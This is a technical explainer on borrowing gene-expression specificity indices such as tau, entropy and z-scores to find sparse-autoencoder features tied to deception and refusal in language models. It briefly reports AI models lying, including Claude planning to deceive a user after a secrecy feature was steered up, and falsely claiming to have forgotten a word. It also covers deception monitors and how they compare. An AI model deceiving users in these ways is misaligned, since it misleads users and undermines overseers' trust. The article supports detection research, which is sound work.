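# Using gene-expression specificity indices to find behaviour-specific features in language models

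## Sparse autoencoder features and the gene-expression comparison

A specificity index measures how concentrated a unit's activity is in a few conditions out of many. Geneticists devised such indices to separate genes that work mainly in one tissue, such as the pancreas, from genes that work everywhere. Similarly, researchers can break a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features, and those studying deception or refusal want the few that are active only when the model deceives or refuses.

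The formulas from genetics can be applied unchanged to sparse autoencoder features, since they require only a table of non-negative numbers with a row for each unit and a column for each condition. It is less obvious whether a score means the same thing for a feature as it does for a gene.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom matches anything a person could name. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with most directions nearly at right angles to one another.

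A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on those activations to pull the directions apart. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe one for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. It has two layers. The encoder takes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and computes an activity for each dictionary entry $i$:

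$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction that belongs to entry $i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total activity, and the penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to exactly zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest activities at each token.

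A feature is one entry of this dictionary and consists of a direction and an activation of zero or more on every token. It "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. One feature fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. Many researchers use "feature" for the dictionary entry, but Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call the entry a "latent" and keep "feature" for the property of the model that the entry may capture.

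SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. If part of a behaviour lies in the variance that the SAE misses, no feature represents that part, so a specificity index cannot score it.

### Why anyone wants features for deception or refusal

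Steering a model means holding a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy at five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. They also asked the model to "forget" a word. It normally claims to have done so, although it cannot. When they raised a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model produced the word and explained that it cannot forget.

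Auditors use features to find out what has changed inside a model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, compare a model before and after fine-tuning that made it misbehave. They select the features whose activations differ most between the two versions, then steer with each and have another language model grade the output. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* treats features as labels on whole texts and includes a case study of how the behaviour of OpenAI's models has changed over time.

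Monitoring is a third use, but the evidence for it is weaker. A feature that fired only during deception would raise few false alarms. But when *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception detectors built on Gemma-2-27B's ordinary activations with ones built on its SAE features, the SAE detectors did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a setting where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals. SAE features seemed to help separate the two there, though not with every method. So SAE features are probably useful for monitoring more because people can interpret them, by reading the texts on which they fire, than because they improve accuracy. SAEs are also not the only source of sparse explanations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using the model's own neurons, and every specificity index applies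 equally well to those.

All three uses begin with a search, because nobody can read through millions of features. Templeton and colleagues found that the features most active on a single prompt often responded to punctuation, syntax or particular words. They got better results by keeping features that fired on every prompt in a set about the concept but not on contrasting prompts. That filter is a crude test of specificity that gives a yes-or-no answer from a handful of prompts, whereas an index gives a graded answer across as many kinds of text as the researcher collects.

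### Gene expression in brief

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and usually then builds a protein from that RNA. The amount of a gene's RNA is its expression level. In RNA sequencing, a laboratory extracts the RNA from a tissue sample, sequences millions of short fragments ("reads") and counts how many match each gene, then corrects the counts for the gene's length and the total number of reads. Repeating this for many tissues gives a table of each gene's expression level in each tissue.

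Some rows of that table have nearly equal values throughout. These are the housekeeping genes, which do jobs every cell needs, such as processing RNA. Other rows have one value far above the rest. Golomb, Yoles and colleagues (2026), in *An information content principle explains regulatory patterns of gene expression*, scored 18,234 human genes across 40 tissues with tau, an index that runs from 0 for equal activity everywhere to 1 for activity in a single tissue. *DHX15*, a housekeeping gene, scored 0.14. The insulin gene, which is active mostly in the pancreas, scored 0.89. Scores clustered towards the two ends, with a substantial group in between.

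The correspondence with language models is simple to set out:

| Gene expression | Language model | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | SAE feature | The unit that receives a score (a row) |
| Tissue | Condition: a labelled class of texts, such as refusals | One column |
| Cell | Text or token | One observation, pooled with others into a column |
| Expression level | Activation | The number in the table |

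The full set of conditions is the panel. Some features are the counterpart of housekeeping genes, because they fire strongly on the marker at the start of every text, whatever follows it.

### Where the comparison fails

Anatomy supplies the tissue categories used in genetics, but a "deceptive answers" condition exists only because someone collected and labelled texts, and another researcher might draw the line elsewhere. Even in genetics, the choice of tissues affects the results. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016, *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics*) recomputed their scores on random sets of five tissues out of 27. The sets that best reproduced the full result all contained the testis, which has more tissue-specific genes than any other tissue. For neural networks, *ConceptTracer* (2026) defines a neuron's selectivity as one concept's share of the neuron's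 total association with all the listed concepts, and notes that shorter lists tend to give higher values.

Tissues also have known family relationships. Golomb and colleagues describe two genes with tau near 0.5. *ZNF101* is elevated in the lymph nodes, tonsils and thymus, all immune tissues, while *DUSP10* is elevated in a scattered group that includes the liver, pancreas and skeletal muscle. Tau does not distinguish these patterns, so the researchers built a tree of cell types from gene activity and counted the changes along its branches that each pattern required. *ZNF101* required 17 changes and *DUSP10* required 45. There is no agreed tree for kinds of deception. A good general deception feature will therefore get a lower specificity score if the panel lists white lies, bluffs and fraud as separate conditions, because it fires on all three.

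Tokens from the same document are not independent observations. A feature that responds to some oddity of a 150-token refusal may fire on dozens of its tokens, but the refusal is still only one example. A researcher who counts each token separately will greatly overestimate the sample size. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the positions within each document and treating documents as the independent draws. Cells from a single donor are not independent either, so the analogy with gene expression mostly holds here, although it makes it easy to mistake tokens for independent samples.

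The dictionary itself is a more serious problem, because feature number 2,191 means something only inside one trained SAE, whereas insulin is the same gene in every laboratory. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features turned up across runs. Stability also depends heavily on the sparsity setting, $k$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs at $k = 64$, about 56% at 128 and almost none at 256.

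The features that vanish seem to be the less important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters, and each has little effect alone. A researcher can also spot many doubtful features without training a second SAE. In *Neighbor Crowding*, six statistics from a single run separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable feature outranked a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time. However, specificity indices tend to give inflated scores to rare features like these.

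Finally, a concept may not correspond to a single feature. Under splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. Under absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does, so a "deception" feature might miss financial fraud because a fraud feature covers it. In either case, an index can give excellent scores to features that each capture only part of the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an SAE with 32,768 features in which the refusal direction in activation space split into at least seven features, including ones for hedging, deferential official language, polite phrasing, apology and the standard opening of a refusal. The same SAE had no marker for confabulation, the confident invention of false answers.

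### Three things "specific" can mean

Tau and entropy measure whether a feature fires in only a few conditions, whichever they are. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi put them among the indices that summarise a gene in a single number, which does not identify the tissue. On a panel with one Turkish condition, a feature that fires only on Turkish would get a perfect score but would be useless to someone looking for deception.

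To test whether a feature is specific to a particular condition, a researcher needs a separate score for each condition, such as the across-condition z-score, which measures how far the feature's value in that condition is above its average. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" in a related sense, to mean that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the concept on a scale from 0 to 3. A feature can score highly on this scale and still be inactive on most examples of the concept.

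An index computed from activations cannot show whether a feature helps produce the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* ranked seven refusal features by how well they separated 147 refusals from 402 wrong answers. The hedge feature ranked first, while the only feature that writes the opening word that carries the causal effect ranked fourth. The behaviour may also cause the feature to fire. For example, an apology feature could fire simply because a refusal is already under way.

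Strong activity is a poor predictor of influence in other tasks as well. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and switched off the active features one at a time. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, which did affect the answer, ranked 70th by activity. They concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked.

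Some researchers define specificity causally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls a circuit (a set of units that together carry out a task) specific if disabling it damages that task more than disabling another task's circuit does. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons, with differences in damage of 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy, respectively. Circuits made of larger components showed no difference.

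These meanings are particularly easy to confuse for deception. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and using a panel of texts *about* deceit will pick out features for the topic. Refusal presents the opposite problem. When a user asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the largest estimated effect on the word "cannot" was a general one for harm, which fires on descriptions of drugs, card theft and violence, and so would also fire on a crime novel. Comparing refusals with a varied panel might well miss this feature, even though it helps cause the refusal.

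### How far the borrowing has gone

Neural-network researchers have long scored units by their selectivity. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) computed a class selectivity index for each neuron in an image classifier, using the class labels of the images that most activated it and weighting each label by the strength of the response.

Entropy, which Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi tested on genes, has already been applied to language models as language activation probability entropy (LAPE). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used it to find neurons tied to one programming language, and Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied it to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a z-score, but defines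 it differently from the gene-expression index, as how far a unit's activation on one data point rises above its average over all data points. A spike on a single text is therefore enough to produce a high value. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression* (2024) instead brought a language-model method to biology, applying SAEs to models trained on single-cell data and finding features that track biological processes.

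Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found tau to be the most robust index for genes, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have computed it on a language model's SAE features, whether for deception, refusal or any other behaviour. Expectations about how it would perform there have to come from its record in genetics and from how entropy performed on SAE features.

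## Choosing conditions and measuring activation

Before computing any specificity index, a researcher must decide which texts belong in each column of the table and how to combine their token activations into one number. A mistake in either decision can make a useless feature look specific or hide a good one, whichever index the researcher uses.

### Labelling texts by what the model did

Telling a model to lie and labelling every reply as deceptive is easy, but some labels may be wrong because the model may not obey. Even when it does, every text in the column comes after an instruction to lie, so a feature that responds to the instruction will look specific to deception. A column of harmful prompts is also a poor sample of refusals, because models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

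A better method is to put the model in a situation where lying would help it, then record what it does. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses five simulated environments of this kind. In one, a candidate counts as deceptive if they claim a stronger outside offer than they hold. Since the simulation specifies the real offer, a program can assign the label without anyone judging the text.

In less controlled settings, another language model usually has to judge each response. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) labelled uninstructed answers from Llama-3.1-70B this way and checked the judge against 120 hand-labelled responses. The judge's labels agreed with the hand labels 85% of the time for fabrication (stating something false) and 82% of the time for omission (leaving out something the user needed). Labelling uninstructed answers seems worth the extra work,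 because a classifier trained on instructed lies detected only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications.

Labelling errors make good features look worse than they are. If 60 of 1,000 answers labelled honest are really deceptive, a perfect deception feature will fire on all 60 and appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate. For several of its datasets, *Telling FIBS* (2026) keeps a text labelled as free of falsehood only if a language model, asked a second question tailored to the scenario, also finds no falsehood in it. By an informal estimate, this filter reduces the share of mislabelled texts from around 6% to less than 2%, but it also discards a large fraction of the texts.

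### A panel with near misses

Comparing deceptive answers with computer code will eliminate features that fire on everything, but not features for conversation, persuasion or the topic of dishonesty, since code contains little of any of them. Eliminating those requires near misses, which are texts that resemble the target in most respects but lack the behaviour. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier deception probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. An SAE feature could have the same fault, and a panel without fiction would not reveal it.

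The worked examples from here on use an invented panel of six conditions, with 1,000 texts in each:

| Condition | Texts | Features it helps to rule out when the target is deception |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | Uninstructed lies: 500 fabrications and 500 omissions | (Target) |
| Honest answers | Truthful replies in the same scenarios | Those for the scenario or its temptations |
| Refusals | Replies in which the model openly declines | Those for withholding information of any kind |
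| Fiction about lying | Stories by the model whose characters deceive each other | Those for lying as a topic |
| Code | Programs in several languages | Those for common symbols and layout |
| General web text | A random sample of web pages | Those for ordinary prose |

Honest and deceptive answers can come from the same prompts, because a model that lies in one sample may tell the truth in the next. A researcher studying refusals would want to include harmful requests that the model answered as a comparison condition. Without them, the researcher could mistake a general feature for harm for a refusal feature.

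In the four conditions that consist of the model's replies, activation should be measured only on the response, because the prompts describe incentives to lie that are present whether or not the model lies. The evidence of deception also seems to be in the response. Luikham's classifiers for uninstructed deception reached a balanced accuracy of 93% on response tokens but only 53% at the last token of the prompt, where guessing would score 50%. A researcher who wants to study both the prompt and the response can follow *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which summarises SAE activations separately for the prompt and the solution.

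### Tokens, texts and averages

Four common measures reduce a feature's activations in a condition to a single number. The token firing rate is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the text firing rate is the share of texts in which it is active at least once. The other two measures use the strength of activation. One is the mean activation over all tokens, and the other is the highest activation in each text, averaged over texts.

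They can give completely different results. Suppose every text is 200 tokens long. Suppose also that a feature reaches 10 on two tokens of each deceptive answer, where the model states the lie, and 1 on 20 tokens of each code sample, perhaps the closing brackets.

| Measure | Deceptive answers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Token firing rate, above 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Mean activation over tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
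| Average of each text's maximum | 10 | 1 |
| Text firing rate, above 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Text firing rate, above 2 | 100% | 0% |

The mean does not show the strong response to lying, and the token firing rate suggests a feature for code. Only the maximum and the text firing rate with a threshold of 2 pick out deception.

A text's mean activation cannot exceed its maximum activation multiplied by the share of tokens on which the feature fires, which is 1% for two tokens in 200. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses this bound to analyse the training of hallucination detectors. When few tokens carry a feature, averaging multiplies the squared size of the training signal by roughly the square of that share, a 10,000-fold reduction in this example.

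Taking the maximum activation over tokens does not always work best, however. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared ways of summarising token activations for texts about companies' environmental, social and governance records. The maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks, but the last token's activation worked best for the environmental one. In *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to search documents, summing activations over tokens was consistently slightly better than taking the maximum. The paper's explanation is that repeated weak activations add useful evidence. That makes sense for search, since a document's topic recurs throughout. Summing or averaging would also suit a behaviour that runs through a whole reply, such as flattery, but not necessarily a lie, which may occupy a single clause.

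The maximum is also sensitive to a single stray spike. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used it to look for features related to quirks deliberately trained into models, taking the highest activation in each prompt and averaging over prompts. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, the background noise was so high that little valid signal remained, and the paper left the SAE results out of its main comparison. The maximum may not have caused all of that noise, but the result is a warning against using the maximum without control texts.

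The text firing rate limits the damage, because a spike of 50 counts no more than an activation of 5. Discarding the strengths may cost little. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers that saw only whether each feature had fired outperformed both classifiers built on the model's ordinary activations and ones built on word counts. Keeping the strengths of the top features did better in some settings. For behaviours confined to a few tokens, the text firing rate is a sensible default:

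$$r_{ic} = \frac{\text{texts in condition } c \text{ with } \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > \theta_i}{\text{all texts in condition } c}$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of a text and $\theta_i$ is the threshold above which feature $i$ counts as active.

Differences in text length can badly distort this measure. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in about 5% of 50-token refusals and 63% of 1,000-token programs, so it will look like a code feature. The maximum activation has the same problem, because a high value is more likely to occur in a longer text. Taking windows of equal length from every condition corrects for this.

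The choice between tokens and texts can reverse a finding. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on audio models and measured firing rates both per frame (a fiftieth of a second) and per recording. Most features fired on under 10% of frames, whereas rates per recording ranged from 0 to 100%. In the speech-recognition model Whisper, the share of features specialised for speech rose from about 2% at layer 6 to 3.5% at layer 7 when they counted frames, but dropped sharply between those layers when they counted recordings. They also needed different cut-offs for calling a feature specialised. Its firing rate on one kind of audio had to exceed its rate on the other kinds by 4 to 20 percentage points when they counted frames, and by 30 to 50 points when they counted recordings.

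Whichever measure is used, the SAE must encode each token before any averaging. Suppose a feature's encoder gives −3 on one token and 1 on the next, before the ReLU. Encoding first gives activations of 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Averaging the model's activations first gives an encoder value of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the feature appears never to have fired.

### When a feature counts as active

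A threshold of zero would include weak activations, which often don't match the feature's interpretation. Templeton and colleagues showed this in 2024 for four features with clear interpretations. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature, and strong activations matched the interpretation consistently, while weak ones matched less consistently. The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transport infrastructure activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts.

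They could not tell why. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is, or the SAE might separate concepts imperfectly. Rounding weak activations to zero made features more specific at the low end of their activation range without substantially worsening the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests the rounding discards little useful information.

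More recent examples fit the same pattern. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict generally. A feature for the Space Shuttle activates weakly on the word "shuttle" in texts unrelated to space, and on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. By analogy, a deception feature might activate weakly on bargaining or surprise parties, and a threshold of zero would count both as deception.

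*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found that raising the activation threshold left fewer features to interpret, although the remaining ones were easier to understand. A strict threshold will also lower recall if a model's subtler lies activate the feature only weakly.

No single activation threshold suits every SAE, because activations have no common scale. *Route Sparse Autoencoder* reports results at a threshold of 15, whereas Aparin and colleagues treated anything above 0.1 as active when they generated descriptions of features. Setting the threshold relative to each feature's range is therefore safer, for example at a fifth of its highest activation in a large separate sample of text. In the example with the closing brackets, that gives the threshold of 2. One unusually high activation would make the threshold too high, so a high percentile of the feature's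 non-zero activations may be a better reference point. Any fraction is arbitrary, so researchers should repeat the scoring at two or three thresholds and be suspicious of features whose ranking depends on the threshold.

### Tokens to leave out

Software that processes texts in batches fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Including these tokens when averaging activation lowers the averages for short texts. In *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a small exercise with GPT-2, this hid nearly all the category-specific features.

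The first token also needs masking, because language models often produce enormous activations there, whatever the text is about. If a feature reaches 300 on the first token of every text, its maximum will be at least 300 in every condition, and later activations will affect the score only if they exceed 300. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and that leaving out the first position reduced this to 3%.

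Masking the first token barely helped with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the figure remained at 99.7%. In each of their ten models, Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features that together reconstruct the dominant direction. These features almost never recur when the SAE is retrained, yet they often top rankings of how much the model depends on each feature. Excluding features aligned with that direction made the top of the ranking far more reproducible. The same filter would probably be a sensible precaution before ranking features by specificity, and it would remove only about 1% of the features that ever fire.

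Chat formatting creates another artefact. Four of the panel's six conditions are model replies, which sit between start-of-turn and end-of-turn markers, while the other two, code and web text, normally have no such markers. A feature that fires on a marker would therefore perfectly separate the replies from the code and web text without responding to their content.

### Balancing the panel

GTEx, a large public collection of human gene-expression data, covers 54 tissue types, including 13 brain regions. *Balancing the transcriptome* (Bondhus, Varma and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects specificity scores. The gene *OLIG1* marks a cell type found only in the brain and spinal cord. If the set of tissues includes only one brain region, the gene's activity there is far above its average over all tissues. When all 13 are included, their high activity raises the average and widens the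 spread, so no single region stands out, even though the gene is just as specific to the brain.

The imbalance makes little difference for most genes. Tau computed with one brain region correlated at 0.989 with tau computed with all 13, and the z-scores correlated at 0.962. But the genes whose scores fell most disproportionately had functions in the brain, so a researcher looking for brain genes would miss the ones they wanted.

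Bondhus and colleagues correct for this by making similar tissues share their weight. They measure how alike each pair of tissues is by the cosine similarity of their expression profiles, and use clustering to arrange the tissues in a tree, with similar ones on nearby branches. Each point $i$ on the tree then receives a weight, starting from zero at the root:

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{n_i} + w_{p(i)}$$

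Here $p(i)$ is the branching point immediately above $i$, $d_i$ is the length of the branch between them, and $n_i$ is the number of tissues at or below $i$. Tissues that share a long branch divide its length among themselves, while a tissue alone on its branch keeps all of it. The weights then enter the across-condition z-score through the mean and standard deviation:

$$z_c = \frac{x_c - \bar{x}_w}{s_w}, \qquad \bar{x}_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad s_w^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_w)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

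Tau adds up how far each tissue falls short of the highest value, and its weighted version multiplies each shortfall by the tissue's weight:

$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1 - x_i / x_{\max})}{\sum_i w_i - w_k}$$

where $k$ is the tissue with the highest value. Equal weights give ordinary tau.

Outside the cerebellum, weighting raised *OLIG1*'s z-scores in brain regions from 1.56–2.03 to 2.22–2.75, above the usual cut-off of 2. It also made the list of brain-specific genes more stable. The overlap between the genes that passed the cut-off with one brain region in the panel and those that passed with 13, measured as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.24 without weights and 0.59 with them. The gains for tau were similar but smaller. Scores fell slightly for genes specific to a tissue with no close relatives. For example, the z-score of *PRSS2* in the pancreas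 fell from 6.38 to 5.40, probably because down-weighting the brain leaves fewer effective tissues.

Language-model panels easily become unbalanced in the same way. Suppose a researcher replaces the single refusal condition with five, for requests about weapons, drugs, malware, fraud and privacy. A general refusal feature fires on 80% of the texts in each of the five and on no other texts. If each refusal condition has its own branch of length 0.1 in the tree, and all five share a branch of length 0.9 to the root, each has a weight of $0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28$. The other five conditions, each alone on a branch of length 1, have a weight of 1.

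| Panel | z-score for a refusal condition | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal condition and five others | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Five refusal conditions and five others, unweighted | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Five refusal conditions and five others, weighted | 1.89 | 0.82 |

The feature has not changed, but without weights it appears only moderately specific. Weighting recovers most of this apparent loss of specificity, and pooling the five kinds into one condition, with 200 texts from each, would recover all of it. Pooling is preferable unless the researcher needs a separate score for each kind.

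Automatic weighting has a drawback for panels with near misses. Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts will have very similar activation profiles, so the clustering would probably put them on neighbouring branches and reduce the weight of both. If they were as close as the refusals in the example, then for a scenario feature that fires equally on both and nowhere else, tau would rise from 0.80 to 0.88 and the z-score from 1.41 to 1.91, even though the honest answers are included to expose such features. A researcher can avoid this by drawing the tree by hand and grouping only conditions that count as versions of the same behaviour. Bondhus and colleagues allow for similarity based on sources other than the expression table.

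### How finely to divide deception

Weighting doesn't determine how many kinds of deception to include. Specificity depends on the level of comparison. For example, the genes *RBFOX1* and *HTR1E* both look specific to neurons when compared across all the body's cell types. Among neurons alone, *RBFOX1* is active in most kinds, whereas *HTR1E* is active in only a few. Both comparisons are correct, and together they give more information about each gene than either would alone.

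Deception features need the same two steps. The six-condition panel, which has a single column for deceptive answers, identifies candidates. A second panel, made up only of kinds of deception, then shows how general each candidate is. For example, if half the deceptive answers are omissions and half are fabrications, a feature that fires on 90% of omissions and no fabrications has the same text firing rate in the first panel, 45%, as a feature that fires on 45% of each. The second panel shows the difference because it measures omissions and fabrications separately.

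Some evidence suggests that the divisions matter. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with prompts for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested them on ten datasets. The best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best kind for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the test results to choose. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, probes trained on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations were not the best on any dataset, which suggests that mixing kinds can obscure the signal. However, no single kind was consistently best, and the comparison included no significance tests.

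Finer categories also require more examples, and some are hard to get. Sixteen kinds of lie with 1,000 texts each would require 16,000 verified lies. Luikham planned to study distortion alongside fabrication and omission, but had to drop it because the model rarely distorted the facts without being told to.

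## Calculating tau, entropy and the z-score

After encoding the texts, a researcher has each feature's text firing rate in each of the panel's six conditions. An index reduces these six rates to one score. The four invented features below show how the main indices calculate this score and where their results differ. Rates are percentages of 1,000 texts.

| Feature | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Refusals | Fiction about lying | Code | Web text |
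|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rare | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shared | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leading feature fires mostly on lies, half as often on refusals and occasionally on everything else. The rare feature fired on three lies and nothing else. The dense feature fires on most texts of every kind, though more often on lies. The shared feature responds to the scenario, so it fires equally on lies and on truthful replies to the same prompts. Only the leading feature looks like a reasonable candidate for deception, and even it is far from specific to lies.

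Here, "dense" refers to the share of texts in which a feature fires. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the word for features active on more than 10% of tokens, a much stronger condition. If every text has 200 tokens, a feature that fires once in 60% of them is active on only 0.3% of tokens.

### Tau

Yanai, Benjamin and colleagues (2005), in *Genome-wide midrange transcription profiles reveal expression level relationships in human tissue specification*, introduced tau because geneticists tended to sort genes into two bins, housekeeping and tissue-specific, and they suspected that much of the interest lay in between. They measured gene activity in 12 normal human tissues and found that more than half of the expression patterns had a tau between 0.15 and 0.85. The formula is

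$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - x_i/x_{\max}\right)}{n-1}$$

where $x_i$ is the unit's value in condition $i$, $x_{\max}$ is its highest value and $n$ is the number of conditions.

For the leading feature, dividing each rate by the highest rate, 40, gives 1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. Subtracting each from 1 gives shortfalls of 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. These add up to 4.25, and dividing by 5 gives a tau of 0.85. The divisor is 5 rather than 6 because the highest condition always has a shortfall of zero. A feature that never fires has a highest rate of zero, so its tau is undefined and it has to be dropped beforehand.

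Rearranging the formula shows what tau responds to:

$$\tau = \frac{n - S}{n-1}, \qquad S = \frac{\sum_i x_i}{x_{\max}}$$

$S$ is the feature's total activity divided by its activity in its best condition, so it is a rough count of the conditions in which the feature is active. It is 1.75 for the leading feature and 2 for the shared one. Two conditions at half strength add as much to $S$ as one at full strength.

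### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a total is spread over categories. Schug, Schuller and colleagues (2005), in *Promoter features related to tissue specificity as measured by Shannon entropy*, applied it to genes because the overall measures then in use mostly counted the tissues in which a gene was active and took no account of how unequal the levels were. The calculation converts each value into a share of the row's total, then takes the entropy of the shares:

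$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Conditions with a share of zero contribute nothing. $H$ runs from 0 bits, when all the activity is in one condition, to $\log_2 n$ bits, when every condition has the same value. Low entropy therefore means high specificity. To get a score that rises with specificity, as tau does, researchers divide by the maximum and subtract from one:

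$$\text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 n}$$

The leading feature's rates total 70, so its shares are 0.571, 0.057, 0.286 and three of 0.029. Their entropy is 1.65 bits. The maximum for six conditions is 2.58 bits, which makes the entropy score 0.36.

Entropy can also be converted to a number of conditions. A feature spread evenly over $m$ conditions has an entropy of $\log_2 m$ bits, so $2^H$ is the number of equally active conditions that would give the same entropy. This number is 2 for the shared feature, the same as $S$, and 3.1 for the leading feature, nearly twice $S$.

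Schug and colleagues checked the entropy measure on 797 human housekeeping genes across 27 tissues. The average entropy was 4.6 bits, close to the maximum of 4.75. One exception was the gene for glycoprotein 2, whose activity was between 250 and 1,000 units in every tissue except the pancreas, where it reached 34,183. Its entropy was therefore as low as a tissue-specific gene's, even though it was active everywhere. Unlike mean activations, firing rates cannot produce such a profile, because they cannot exceed 100%. A feature that fires on 60% of texts in every other condition can have a tau of at most 0.40.

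### The across-condition z-score

The z-score differs from the other two in giving every condition its own score:

$$z_c = \frac{x_c - \bar{x}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the feature's mean over the conditions and $s$ is the sample standard deviation. The leading feature has a mean of 11.7 and a standard deviation of 15.6, so its z-score is 1.82 for deceptive answers, 0.54 for refusals and negative for the other four conditions. Researchers take a feature's highest z-score when comparing z with an index that gives one number per feature.

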